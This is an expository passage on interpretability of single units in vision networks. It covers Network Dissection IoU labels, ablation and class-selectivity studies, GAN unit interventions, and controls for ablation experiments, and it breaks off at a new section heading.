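A segmentation model is a network that predicts which pixels belong to which object. Using one let the team score images that nobody had labelled, but its outlines are rough, with an average IoU of only 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts. A 2020 label of "airplane" therefore means that the unit's active region overlaps with the pixels that another network predicted to be airplanes.

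### What an IoU of 4% can mean

For example, 1,000 photographs of 10,000 pixels each contain 10 million pixels, and grass might cover 10% of them, or 1 million. With the 2020 threshold, a unit is active on 1% of the pixels, or 100,000. If all of those lie on grass, the intersection is 100,000 and the union is 1 million, so the IoU is 0.10. No unit can score higher for grass on these photographs, because the threshold limits its active region to a tenth of the grass area.

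In general, the highest possible IoU is the smaller of the two areas divided by the larger:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest IoU, top 1% active | Highest IoU, top 0.5% active |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A unit that is active only on sky would fail the 4% cut-off if sky covered 30% of the pixels. The table also shows that the same score can arise in opposite ways. A score of 0.10 for grass means that the whole active region is on grass but covers only a tenth of the grass. For kites that cover 0.1% of the pixels, the same score means that the active region includes every kite, but nine-tenths of the region is on something else.

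To pass the cut-off for grass, the unit needs about 42,000 of its 100,000 active pixels on grass, compared with the 10,000 expected by chance. A score of 4% therefore reflects a real association in this case, though more than half of the active region may not be on grass.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 2017 paper for not explaining the cut-off and notes that even its best examples reach an IoU of only about 30%. The arithmetic partly addresses this criticism, since a low score can come from the cut-off rather than a poor match, but it also shows that a single cut-off is much stricter for some concepts than for others. Bau and colleagues defended their choice by reporting that different cut-offs changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking of the networks. That is a good reason to trust the comparison between networks, but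 it doesn't help to decide whether "grass" is the right name for a particular unit.

IoU improves on simpler scores by penalising labels that are too broad as well as labels that are too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds to pets. The label "pet" gets an IoU of 1, "dog" gets 0.67 and "animal" gets 0.5. If the score were only the share of the unit's activating images that fit the label, "animal" would do as well as "pet". IoU was one of only five scores, out of 18, to pass both of the paper's tests.

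### The airplane unit

The best-known example from 2020 is unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a CNN trained in this case to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, although the training labels include "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but no airplanes.

A rough estimate suggests that most of the unit's active region lies on something other than airplanes. The paper lists five scene classes related to aviation, about 1.4% of the total. If airplanes filled a fifth of every picture in those classes and appeared nowhere else, they would cover about 0.27% of all pixels. The unit is active on 1% of pixels, so at most 27% of its active region could lie on airplanes. With an IoU of 9.0%, the actual share would be about 10%, and the active region would include about 39% of the airplane pixels. The very highest activations may lie on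 airplanes more often.

Bau and colleagues also tested the unit on ImageNet, whose photographs and classes had not been used to train the network. They counted an image as an airplane if the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4. This rule separated the two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane", from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplanes accepted and the share of other images rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

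This is much better evidence about the unit's tuning than the IoU, because the label came from one set of images and was tested on another. Even so, "airplane detector" is too strong. If the rule correctly classified 85.6% of pictures with airplanes and 85.6% of those without, it would accept 14.4% of the pictures without airplanes. Only 0.2% of ImageNet's classes are airplanes, so if the classes were equally large, about one in 85 accepted pictures would show an airplane.

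A unit in another network, GoogLeNet, gives a hint about what the rest might be. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the original paper, describes this unit as responding to both jets and white ellipsoids. One could test unit 150 for the same response by replacing the airplanes in a set of photographs with airships or white vans.

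### Rotating the units

Naming single units makes sense only if they are better candidates for names than arbitrary mixtures of units. Earlier research had suggested that they are not. The 2017 team tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early CNN, which they had trained on scenes. They applied a random rotation to the 256 activations at each position, producing 256 new numbers, each a mixture of all the original activations.

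Suppose a snow unit has activation s and a tree unit has activation t. Rotating these two activations by 45 degrees gives (s + t)/√2 and (t − s)/√2. Later layers can recover s and t by adding and subtracting these numbers, but neither mixture is likely to match snow or trees as well as the original units did.

After a full rotation, the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller falls. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and saw a drop in both. They also retrained AlexNet's later layers, reaching 51.7% accuracy on rotated activations and 51.9% on the originals. The network therefore performed about equally well when its units matched far fewer different concepts.

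The experiment supports labelling units rather than random mixtures of them. It doesn't show that units are the best parts to label, because other mixtures might match concepts better, and people now search for these with sparse autoencoders. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared sparse autoencoder features with the labelled objects in ADE20K, one of Broden's sources. On almost every measure, they matched the objects better than features from three older methods of decomposing activations.

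Later research has partly explained why units are special. A function like ReLU acts on each unit separately, so it treats the directions that correspond to single units differently from all others. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports an experiment in which the activation functions favoured other directions, and the activations clustered around those instead. Units may therefore be special because of the network's design. They are still not arbitrary, since *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that CNNs trained from different random starts resemble each other more closely unit by unit than after a random rotation.

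The same reasoning is relevant to vision transformers. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) examined the vectors between a language model's blocks, which don't pass through a function like ReLU, and found that single entries were only slightly special, which it contrasts with the strong effect in vision networks. If vision transformers behave similarly, that is another reason to label the numbers in the middle of each feed-forward step rather than the vectors between blocks.

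### Removing units from a scene classifier

An IoU label describes tuning. To study causal roles, Bau and colleagues removed units from the VGG-16 scene classifier in their 2020 paper by forcing their activations to zero, without retraining. They first removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer on its own and measured how well the network could still tell each scene class from all the others. For "ski resort", the four units that did most damage had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The team then removed units in groups:

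| Units removed | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

For other classes too, accuracy depended mostly on a small group of units in this layer. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points. The team ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on separate ones, so chance in selecting the units doesn't explain the result.

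The 20 ski-resort units are also used for other classes. Removing them lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points, and one class out of 365 can account for at most 0.27 points of that drop.

Bau and colleagues found the important units by removing them and only then looked at their labels. The experiment therefore shows that these four units matter for recognizing ski resorts, but not that anyone could have picked them out from their labels. This weakens their conclusion that the network breaks scene recognition down into simpler problems, such as finding snow and mountains.

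The labels are some evidence, because the program assigned them without using the ablation results and so did not choose "snow" to suit the ski resort. But a reader still has to judge whether the four labels suit the class, and "house" and "tree" would suit many outdoor scenes. It would help to know how often four units picked at random from the same layer have labels that seem just as fitting.

In a stronger test, researchers would use the labels to predict which classes the model would recognize less accurately without the "snow" units. They would then remove those units and, as a control, an equal number of units with other labels but similar average activations.

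In the 2020 paper's ablation experiments, units that ranked among the four most important for many classes tended to have a higher IoU. The score therefore gives some indication of how widely the network uses a unit, but not of which classes the unit affects, as people would expect from a label such as "snow".

The team also examined adversarial images, which contain changes too small for a person to see that make the network give a wrong answer. One such change made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. Activation fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas, although the picture contained no beds or sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those important for the original class or the false one. This agrees with the ablation results, but it also limits what we can infer about a unit's tuning from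 its label, because a unit that finds beds in ordinary photographs can be highly active where there is no bed.

### Removing trees from generated churches

Experiments on an image generator avoid the problem of order. A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture resembling its training images. The generator's units act before the picture exists, so the label "tree unit" means that the unit is active where trees later appear, not that it detects trees.

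In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues used a generator trained on photographs of churches. They ranked the 512 units of one layer by their IoU with trees, then removed the top 20. Across 10,000 generated images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows that trees had hidden.

Here the label came first and predicted a specific effect, so this is a much stronger test than the one on the classifier. It still doesn't establish the role of any single unit. An earlier layer might activate both the units that draw trees and others that draw nothing. Those other units would also have a high IoU, and removing all 20 together wouldn't reveal them. The outcome also isn't fully independent of the label, because the same segmentation model located the trees both for labelling the units and for measuring the effect of removing them.

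An earlier paper from the same group suggests that overlap is a useful but imperfect guide to causal effect. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, defined the average causal effect of a set of units U on a concept c as

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

where s_c marks the parts of the picture that show c, x_on is the picture with the units forced on, x_off is the picture with them set to zero, and E is the average over images and positions. They searched for the units with the greatest effect on trees, using the IoU scores as a starting point. Removing those units eliminated more trees than removing the same number with the highest IoU.

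The 2018 paper also tested whether removing units associated with obvious flaws, such as distorted patches, made generated pictures more realistic. The researchers looked at the ten top-activating images for each of 512 units and flagged 20 units whose images showed flaws. Removing those 20 lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is lower for more realistic ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random removals. The flags came from people looking at top-activating images rather than from IoU, but these simple labels correctly predicted the effect of removing the units as a group.

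### Where doors could not be added

To test whether door units were enough to produce a door, the 2020 team set the 20 units with the highest IoU for doors to a high activation at one position. A new door usually appeared when that position was on a building, particularly where there was already a window, and its size and style suited the wall. Almost nothing changed when the position was on a tree or in the sky.

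In the 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues traced a similar intervention through the later layers and found that it had a larger effect near buildings than near trees or sky. The door units are therefore sufficient to produce a door only in some contexts. A more accurate label would be "adds a door where the surroundings allow one", but no overlap score could have shown that the effect depends on the surroundings.

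Removing units also erased some objects more completely than others. In pictures of conference rooms, removing 20 units chosen for their causal effect erased most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or fewer. The researchers suggest that the generator has learned that a conference room must have chairs. Another possible explanation is that the remaining units could still draw the tables and chairs. In a generator of dining rooms, 31 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables, so removing 20 would have left at least 11. Removing more table units from the conference room generator would help to distinguish these explanations, because the tables should eventually disappear if the remaining units were drawing them.

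### Changing the photographs, the vocabulary or the threshold

A label is only the best match among the concepts on a list, for one set of images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labelled the same 123 units of a scene classifier twice, once with images from ADE20K and once with images from Pascal, another of Broden's sources. By their count, 60 units received very different labels (69 in the fuller table in their appendix). Some examples:

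| Unit | Label from ADE20K (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.082) | Potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | Runway (0.071) | Airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |

Only 7 of the 69 units in the appendix passed the 4% cut-off for both of their labels. Few of the disagreements therefore arise because a unit responds to both objects, as unit 239 might to pool tables and horses.

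Differences in concept frequency probably explain more. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images. If dogs fill a fifth of each image they appear in, they cover 2.4% of the pixels in Pascal and 0.1% in ADE20K. With a threshold of 0.5%, a dog unit's active region could lie entirely on dogs in Pascal. In ADE20K, at least four-fifths of it must lie on other things, which may determine the label. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing images similar to the model's training images.

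The names also depend on the vocabulary of concepts available. In the 2018 study, one generator unit was consistently active on the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures, but the program could not label it confidently because the segmentation model had no concept for such bars. A missing concept can also lead to a wrong name. People described one AlexNet unit as responding to horizontal lines, but the program called it "crosswalk". Later work has loosened this restriction. For example, *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) allows logical combinations of concepts, and *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) accepts any word list and any images.

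The threshold can favour a label that is too narrow. The grass unit has 100,000 active pixels out of 10 million. If lawns cover 2% of all pixels and 60,000 of the active pixels lie on lawns, "lawn" scores 60,000 / 240,000, or 0.25. "Grass" can't score above 0.10, so the unit gets the label "lawn" even if it responds almost as strongly to every meadow.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found that labels change with the threshold, and that lowering it favours some types of concept over others. They therefore divide a unit's activations into several ranges and label each one. Their experiments suggest that networks use several of these ranges to make decisions, and *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) also reports that lower activations matter for predictions. A name based on the top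 0.5% or 1% of activations may therefore leave out others that affect the output.

Two newer methods make it easier to check a label. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) resamples the images many times and gives each unit a set of possible concepts, with a statistical guarantee on how likely the set is to include the right one. Resampling one collection can't show how the labels would change with a different collection, so it doesn't replace the comparison Ramaswamy and colleagues made.

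*LINE* (2026) tests a unit's tuning directly by using an image-editing model to remove the object the unit was named after from photographs. Removing a volcano reduced the activation of the "volcano" unit almost to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another unit. The same kind of edit could settle the disagreement over unit 435, which gets the label "runway" from ADE20K and "airplane" from Pascal. If the activation stays high after airplanes are removed from photographs of runways, "runway" is the better name.

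## Class selectivity and what happens when units are removed

Class selectivity requires only a class label for each image, whereas Network Dissection requires images in which a person or another network has outlined the objects. A researcher can therefore compute class selectivity for every unit in a classifier with one pass over the test set. Researchers may be tempted to give a unit with a high value a label such as "dog unit", but they have disagreed since 2018 about whether models rely on such units.

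### One number from class averages

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index that neuroscientists use for single neurons:

selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

A convolutional unit's activation for an image is the mean of its activation map, and its class average is the mean of those activations over the images in a class. μmax is the highest class average, and μrest is the mean over all the other classes. Activations after ReLU are never negative, so the selectivity index runs from 0, for a unit with the same average on every class, to 1, for a unit that is active on only one class.

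Suppose the grass unit averages 6 on photographs of sheep and 2 on everything else. Its index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2), or 0.5. A unit that averages 0.06 on sheep and 0.02 on everything else also scores 0.5, because the scale cancels out, but removing this second unit may have little effect on later layers.

The index also undervalues units that are informative about many classes. In a ten-class problem, a unit that averages 6 on five classes and 0 on the other five divides the classes perfectly, but μrest is 24/9, or 2.67, and the index is only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they got similar results when they repeated their analysis with mutual information, which counts information about several classes.

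### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues studied a fully connected network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer CNN trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the test loss rose. The loss is a measure of error that also reflects the model's confidence. They compared this rise with each unit's selectivity using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are reversed and 0 if they are unrelated.

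The correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095 on MNIST, where many highly selective units did almost no damage when removed. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

The correlation of −0.428 pools units from every layer. In this network, selectivity rose with depth while the damage from ablation fell, so pooling would give a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated it layer by layer, the early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. People mostly give labels like "dog unit" to units in later layers, so the lack of a relationship there is more relevant to labelling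 than the pooled correlation.

Some simple statistics do predict how much damage removing a unit causes. Researchers who shrink networks by deleting units have had success choosing them by the sum of each unit's absolute weights. Selectivity was unrelated to that sum in the ImageNet network and negatively related to it in the CIFAR-10 network. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and warned that studying them could mislead researchers about how a network works. The same doubt applies to linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) points out that probes also pick out highly selective units as the most important.

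### Damage to a few classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides the damage from removing a unit. They removed single units from the CNNs AlexNet and ResNet18 and measured accuracy separately for each class.

One unit in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy across all 365 classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. The test used 200 photographs per class, or 73,000 in all, so the overall drop amounts to about 146 more errors. There were 46 more errors on youth hostels and 30 more on bedrooms, together equal to about half the net increase. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than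 half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Averaging over classes explains part of the dispute. A unit with a selectivity of 1 outputs zero for every class but one, so setting it to zero affects only that class. With 365 classes of equal size, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points, even if the network then fails on every image of that class. Removing an unselective unit has no such limit. Morcos and colleagues measured loss, which has no fixed maximum, but they also averaged over all classes. Consistent with this reasoning, Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective AlexNet units did less damage overall and more damage to the worst-affected class.

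Some classes will lose accuracy by chance, so the largest drop among 365 classes is bound to look bad. Zhou and colleagues therefore applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, as in the Network Dissection experiments, and removed single directions from the rotated activations. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed real units, so chance doesn't explain the whole effect.

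They also tested whether simple statistics could predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most. They trained AlexNet five times from different random starts, fitted a simple classifier to the units of three copies, and tested it on the other two. The classifier correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 38.1% of units when given each unit's selectivity for every class, and for 38.7% when given overlap scores from Network Dissection. Picking one of the 365 classes at random would be correct about 0.3% of the time.

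This is evidence that selectivity carries information about causal role, because the classifier was not trained on any ablations from the networks on which it was tested. It was still wrong for about six units in ten. Leavitt and Morcos also note that the class that suffered was not always the one for which the unit was selective. A researcher who labels a unit "supports the class sheep" because sheep excite it most should therefore expect to be wrong fairly often.

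How much any single unit matters also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues trained the network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, on the last convolutional layer. Removing one unit from that layer then did much less damage to its worst-hit class, and Network Dissection could label far fewer units there. Single units in the previous layer became more important. Two networks with similar accuracy can therefore differ in how much a label on a single unit reveals about the output.

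### Training networks to be less selective

To test whether networks need to develop selective units at all, which ablation can't show, Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity of all the units to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × (mean selectivity)

A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. The index is differentiable, so training can adjust the weights to change it. The team left out the final layer, whose units must be selective because they are the class scores.

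In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, mean class selectivity was 0.35 and test accuracy was 51.57% without a penalty on selectivity. A moderate penalty lowered selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and below 0.10 it got steadily worse. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and a strong reward brought it down to about 25%. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

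Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. The CIFAR-10 result supports this better than the Tiny ImageNet result, where accuracy fell once selectivity was very low.

A network might also lower the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units into mixtures of them. To check this, the team searched each layer for the mixture with the highest selectivity. This maximum generally fell as the penalty grew, so the network had not simply moved its selectivity into mixtures. However, the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, where the penalised networks still had mixtures that responded strongly to particular classes, even though their individual units were less selective.

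Because these experiments compare different networks, they show that a network can learn to classify images with less selective units, but not that an ordinary network makes no use of the selective units it has. For example, removing the bed unit from the trained AlexNet made it worse at recognising youth hostels, even though AlexNet might well have learned to recognise them without that unit.

Class selectivity also changes during training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked it in ResNet-50 over 90 epochs, or passes over the ImageNet training images. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch, then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

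Ranadive and colleagues applied a strong penalty to selectivity in the early and middle layers only. Applying it from the start of training made the network significantly less accurate, but starting it after one to five epochs had hardly any effect. They suggest that the selective units in these layers of a trained network are left over from the first epochs. Selectivity may emerge then because an untrained network behaves almost linearly, so later layers can use crude class information from earlier ones. Early and late layers did have similar activations during the first epochs, though this doesn't establish that the similarity causes the selectivity.

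They also removed units cumulatively from the trained network. Removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units in random order in the early and middle layers, but more damage in the last group of layers. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and damage in later layers when they removed units one at a time, so the result may depend on how many units are removed together.

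### Eight filters at a time

The strongest recent evidence that selectivity can identify units with a particular causal role comes from groups of units. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) trained a CNN with 224 units, which they call filters, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They chose eight filters for a target class, such as "dog", and intervened in two ways.

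In one test, they took an image from a class other than the target and multiplied the activations of the eight filters by 30, 50 or 70. A trial succeeded if the network's answer changed to the target class and the probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. With 90 pairs of starting and target classes and three multipliers, there were 270 trials. In the other test, they set the filters to zero on images of the target class that the network had classified correctly.

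| How the eight filters were chosen | Answer changed to the target | Fall in accuracy on the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity, keeping only filters whose top class is the target | 76.3% | 38.3 points |
| Selectivity alone | 58.9% | Not tested |
| At random | 6.7% | 3.6 points |

The extra rule deals with filters that respond to several classes. Filter 81 in the last convolutional layer, for example, scores 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats. A search for cat filters might include it, but amplifying it would strengthen "dog" more than "cat". Early in the project, asking for a cat sometimes raised the network's confidence in "dog". The rule excludes filter 81 from the cat group using only the recorded activations.

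Both selection methods therefore use an easily computed statistic to predict the effect of an intervention that played no part in the selection, which a valid label must be able to do. Removing more filters widened the gap between chosen and random groups, from 11.2 points with three filters to 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight. The method failed for deer, where the gap was only 4.7 points.

The size of the network limits how far the result generalises. It has three convolutional layers and reached 84.66% accuracy. Eight filters make up 3.6% of the total. In a model with tens of thousands of units and a thousand classes, many more units might contribute to recognising a dog, and each unit's top class might be much less clear.

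The amplification was also extreme. The paper's sample entries describe a first-layer filter with a mean activation of 0.128 and a range of 0 to 0.31. Multiplying its mean by 50 gives 6.4, about 20 times the top of that range. The rest of the network may respond differently to such a large signal than to an ordinary one. With a multiplier of 10, the success rate was 44%. The removal test avoids amplification, so it is better evidence that the network uses the filters on ordinary images.

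The comparison shows that selective filters push the answer towards a particular class, but it is a poor measure of how much disruption the random filters cause. Even if amplifying random filters changed the answer every time to one of the nine other classes at random, it would hit the target only 11% of the time, so their rate of 6.7% does not mean that amplifying them does little.

The random groups matched the chosen ones in number, but Chouman and colleagues don't report matching them by layer or typical activation. If most of the chosen filters are in the last convolutional layer, some of their advantage may come from being close to the output. The team also seems to have calculated selectivity on the same test images used for the removals, but this probably made little difference because the averages covered so many images.

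There are too few trials to measure the benefit of the extra rule precisely. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends stating which inputs and interventions a causal claim covers and giving a confidence interval for the result. For n independent trials, a cautious 95% interval extends √(ln 40 / 2n) on either side of the observed rate. With 270 trials that is 8.3 points, so the intervals are 68.0% to 84.6% with the rule and 50.6% to 67.2% without it. The gap between them is only 0.8 points, and the trials aren't independent, because each pair of classes appears three times. Both methods beat random filters by far too much for these limitations to matter.

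Chouman and colleagues' selectivity uses entropy to measure how unevenly a filter's average activation is spread over the classes, so it is also a different quantity from the index above. With ten classes, the grass unit's index of 0.5 would become 0.04 on this scale. The published formula gives each filter one number, but ranking dogs above cats for filter 81 requires a number for each class. The ranking must therefore use something else, perhaps the class averages themselves, and anyone repeating the experiment would need to know what it was.

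### Units selective for faces and scenes

Neuroscientists usually study broader categories than the classes of an image classifier. To find brain regions selective for faces or scenes, they scan people's brains while showing them a standard set of pictures, called a localizer, and look for areas that respond more to one category than to others.

Dipani and Ratan Murty used a localizer from human brain imaging to find the selective units in their 35 networks. They conclude that category selectivity in the networks differs systematically from selectivity in human visual cortex, which means a "face unit" in a model may not correspond to a face region in a person. Their tests of necessity and sufficiency concerned brain activity, so the results don't contradict evidence that a model needs its face units to recognise faces.

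Prince and colleagues provide such evidence. They found that removing units selective for different categories caused different recognition failures. They chose the units by testing each one statistically, with a correction for the large number of tests, and found more selective units towards the output. Such a test can select a unit with a small but consistent preference for faces, whereas the index of Morcos and colleagues depends on the size of the preference. Prince and colleagues also removed all the units selective for a category together, so their result is closer to that of Chouman's team than to the ablation of single units.

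### One unit or many

A small example helps reconcile the conflicting results on removal. Suppose three units each add 2 to the "sheep" score on some photograph, and nothing else affects that score. The "sheep" score is then 6. If the "mountain goat" score is 3, the network classifies the photograph as "sheep". Removing any one unit lowers the "sheep" score to 4, so the classification stays the same. Removing two lowers it to 2, and the classification changes to "mountain goat".

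Someone who ablated the three units one at a time and measured accuracy would conclude that none of them mattered for this photograph, but someone who ablated them together would conclude that they were essential. Both measurements would be correct, and "supports the class sheep" would describe all three units.

Real networks show a similar pattern. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study in which Amjad, Liu and Geiger agreed with Morcos and colleagues about single units but, when they removed units cumulatively, found signs that selectivity was beneficial. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups had a negligible effect.

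The studies also measured different things. Morcos and colleagues measured how much a unit matters to the whole network, whereas a label such as "dog unit" describes which answers the unit affects. Selectivity predicts a unit's overall importance poorly and the class it affects most moderately well. In one small network, selectivity was a good guide to groups of units that affect a chosen class.

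### When removing a unit changes almost nothing

A unit can carry information that the model uses even if removing it has a negligible effect. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit in a language model that distinguishes grammatical words such as "the" from words with more content. Removing it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, or about 0.1% in a word's probability. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since many units carry the same distinction. It recommends removing the feature's direction instead, by subtracting the part of every activation vector that lies along it, which removes the distinction from all of those units at once.

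The effect may also be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a median effect of 0.000024 for single neurons in a language model, about a quarter of the smallest effect the method could distinguish from rounding error. The correlation between rankings from two separate halves of the data was 0.059 for single neurons, 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100.

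Noise this large would hide a real relationship with selectivity. If two measurements of the damage correlate at only 0.059, even a statistic that tracked the true damage perfectly would correlate with either measurement at about √0.059, or 0.24. This may be less of a problem in vision models, which are often smaller and whose single units can have large effects, as the bed unit did. Still, a correlation near zero is weak evidence against a relationship until someone has shown that repeated measurements of the damage agree.

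Later layers can also compensate for a removed unit by changing their activations, whereas redundant units were already carrying the information before the removal. The network's weights stay fixed during an ablation, but a unit that the removed one used to suppress can become active. In the language model GPT-2, for example, components called "backup name movers" take over copying a name when the components that normally do it are removed.

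The experiments on vision models described above don't measure how much other units compensated for the ablated ones. One way to measure this would be to record the later layers' activations for the image in the intact network, then repeat the ablation while holding other units at their recorded values. If the sheep score falls further than in an ordinary ablation, those units had been making up for part of the loss.

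### When removing a unit changes too much

A large effect from removing a unit can also be misleading, because the replacement value may be one that the network never normally receives. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's activation with its average did more damage than replacing it with zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. Selectivity may explain the difference. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, so its average is 1. Setting it to 0 changes its activation on only a tenth of the images, while setting it to 1 gives it a value on every image that it never normally takes.

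However, components without a ReLU may almost never output exactly zero. A researcher can instead copy in the component's activation from another image, which is at least a value the component really produces. If the result changes a lot with the choice of replacement value, the replacement itself probably causes some of the damage.

Researchers can also easily remove the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined the small version of GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads. Each head computes part of an attention step, and a matrix then mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer. Huang found existing code that was supposed to remove one head but instead zeroed a slice of the mixed output, which contains contributions from all the heads in the layer.

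If two heads output a and b, and a matrix mixes them into a + b and a − b, then zeroing the first mixed output to remove the first head is a mistake. It leaves 0 and a − b, which removes half of each head's contribution. The correct method sets a to zero before the mixing, which leaves b and −b.

Huang measured the effect of removing each of the 144 heads with both methods. The two sets of effects correlated at only 0.057, and their rankings at 0.110. The methods' lists of the five most important heads had none in common. This shows that a faulty ablation can produce a plausible list of important parts, with nothing in the list to reveal the fault. Because one method was wrong, the result doesn't show that two valid kinds of ablation would disagree this much.

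The same mistake is possible in vision transformers, which also have attention heads. A similar mistake is possible in CNNs, many of which rescale and shift each channel after the convolution, a step called batch normalisation. If a researcher zeroes the channel before this step, the shift can turn the zero into a positive constant, and the unit then stays active for every image.

### Controls for an ablation

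Huang's corrected experiment is a useful example for vision research. GPT-2 had to continue a repeated sequence of words and was 99.5% accurate, so removing a head could make it much less confident without changing many answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right word, which can change even when the answer stays the same. In an image classifier, the class score or its log-probability would serve the same purpose.

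Huang chose the five most important heads on one half of the examples and measured their effect on the other half. This step matters because, when many units are ranked by how much damage their removal causes, some will rank near the top by chance. Zhou and colleagues, unlike Bau and colleagues in their later work on scene classifiers, measured everything on a single validation set, so their figures for the five and ten most damaging units are probably somewhat too high.

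Removing the five heads lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats on the new examples. Huang compared this with removing 1,000 random sets of five heads, which lowered it by an average of 0.029 nats, and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads, which lowered it by an average of 0.051. None of the random sets lowered it as much as the chosen five. In a vision model, the control units should also match the chosen ones in average activation and in their weights to the next layer.

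Even these controls didn't show that the heads were specific to copying. Huang also measured the heads' effect on arithmetic questions and calculated how much more they mattered for copying. About 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large, and 27% did in a repeat with more examples. The heads clearly affect copying, but they may be important for many tasks.

If removing a "dog unit" lowers accuracy on dogs by 20 points, the researcher should also measure the drop for cats, horses and trucks, then check how often removing matched units produces an equally large gap between dogs and the other classes. Chouman and colleagues' main removal test compares chosen and random filters on the target class only, so it doesn't show whether removing the dog filters would reduce accuracy on cats just as much.

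## Judging a unit from a synthesised image of what excites it

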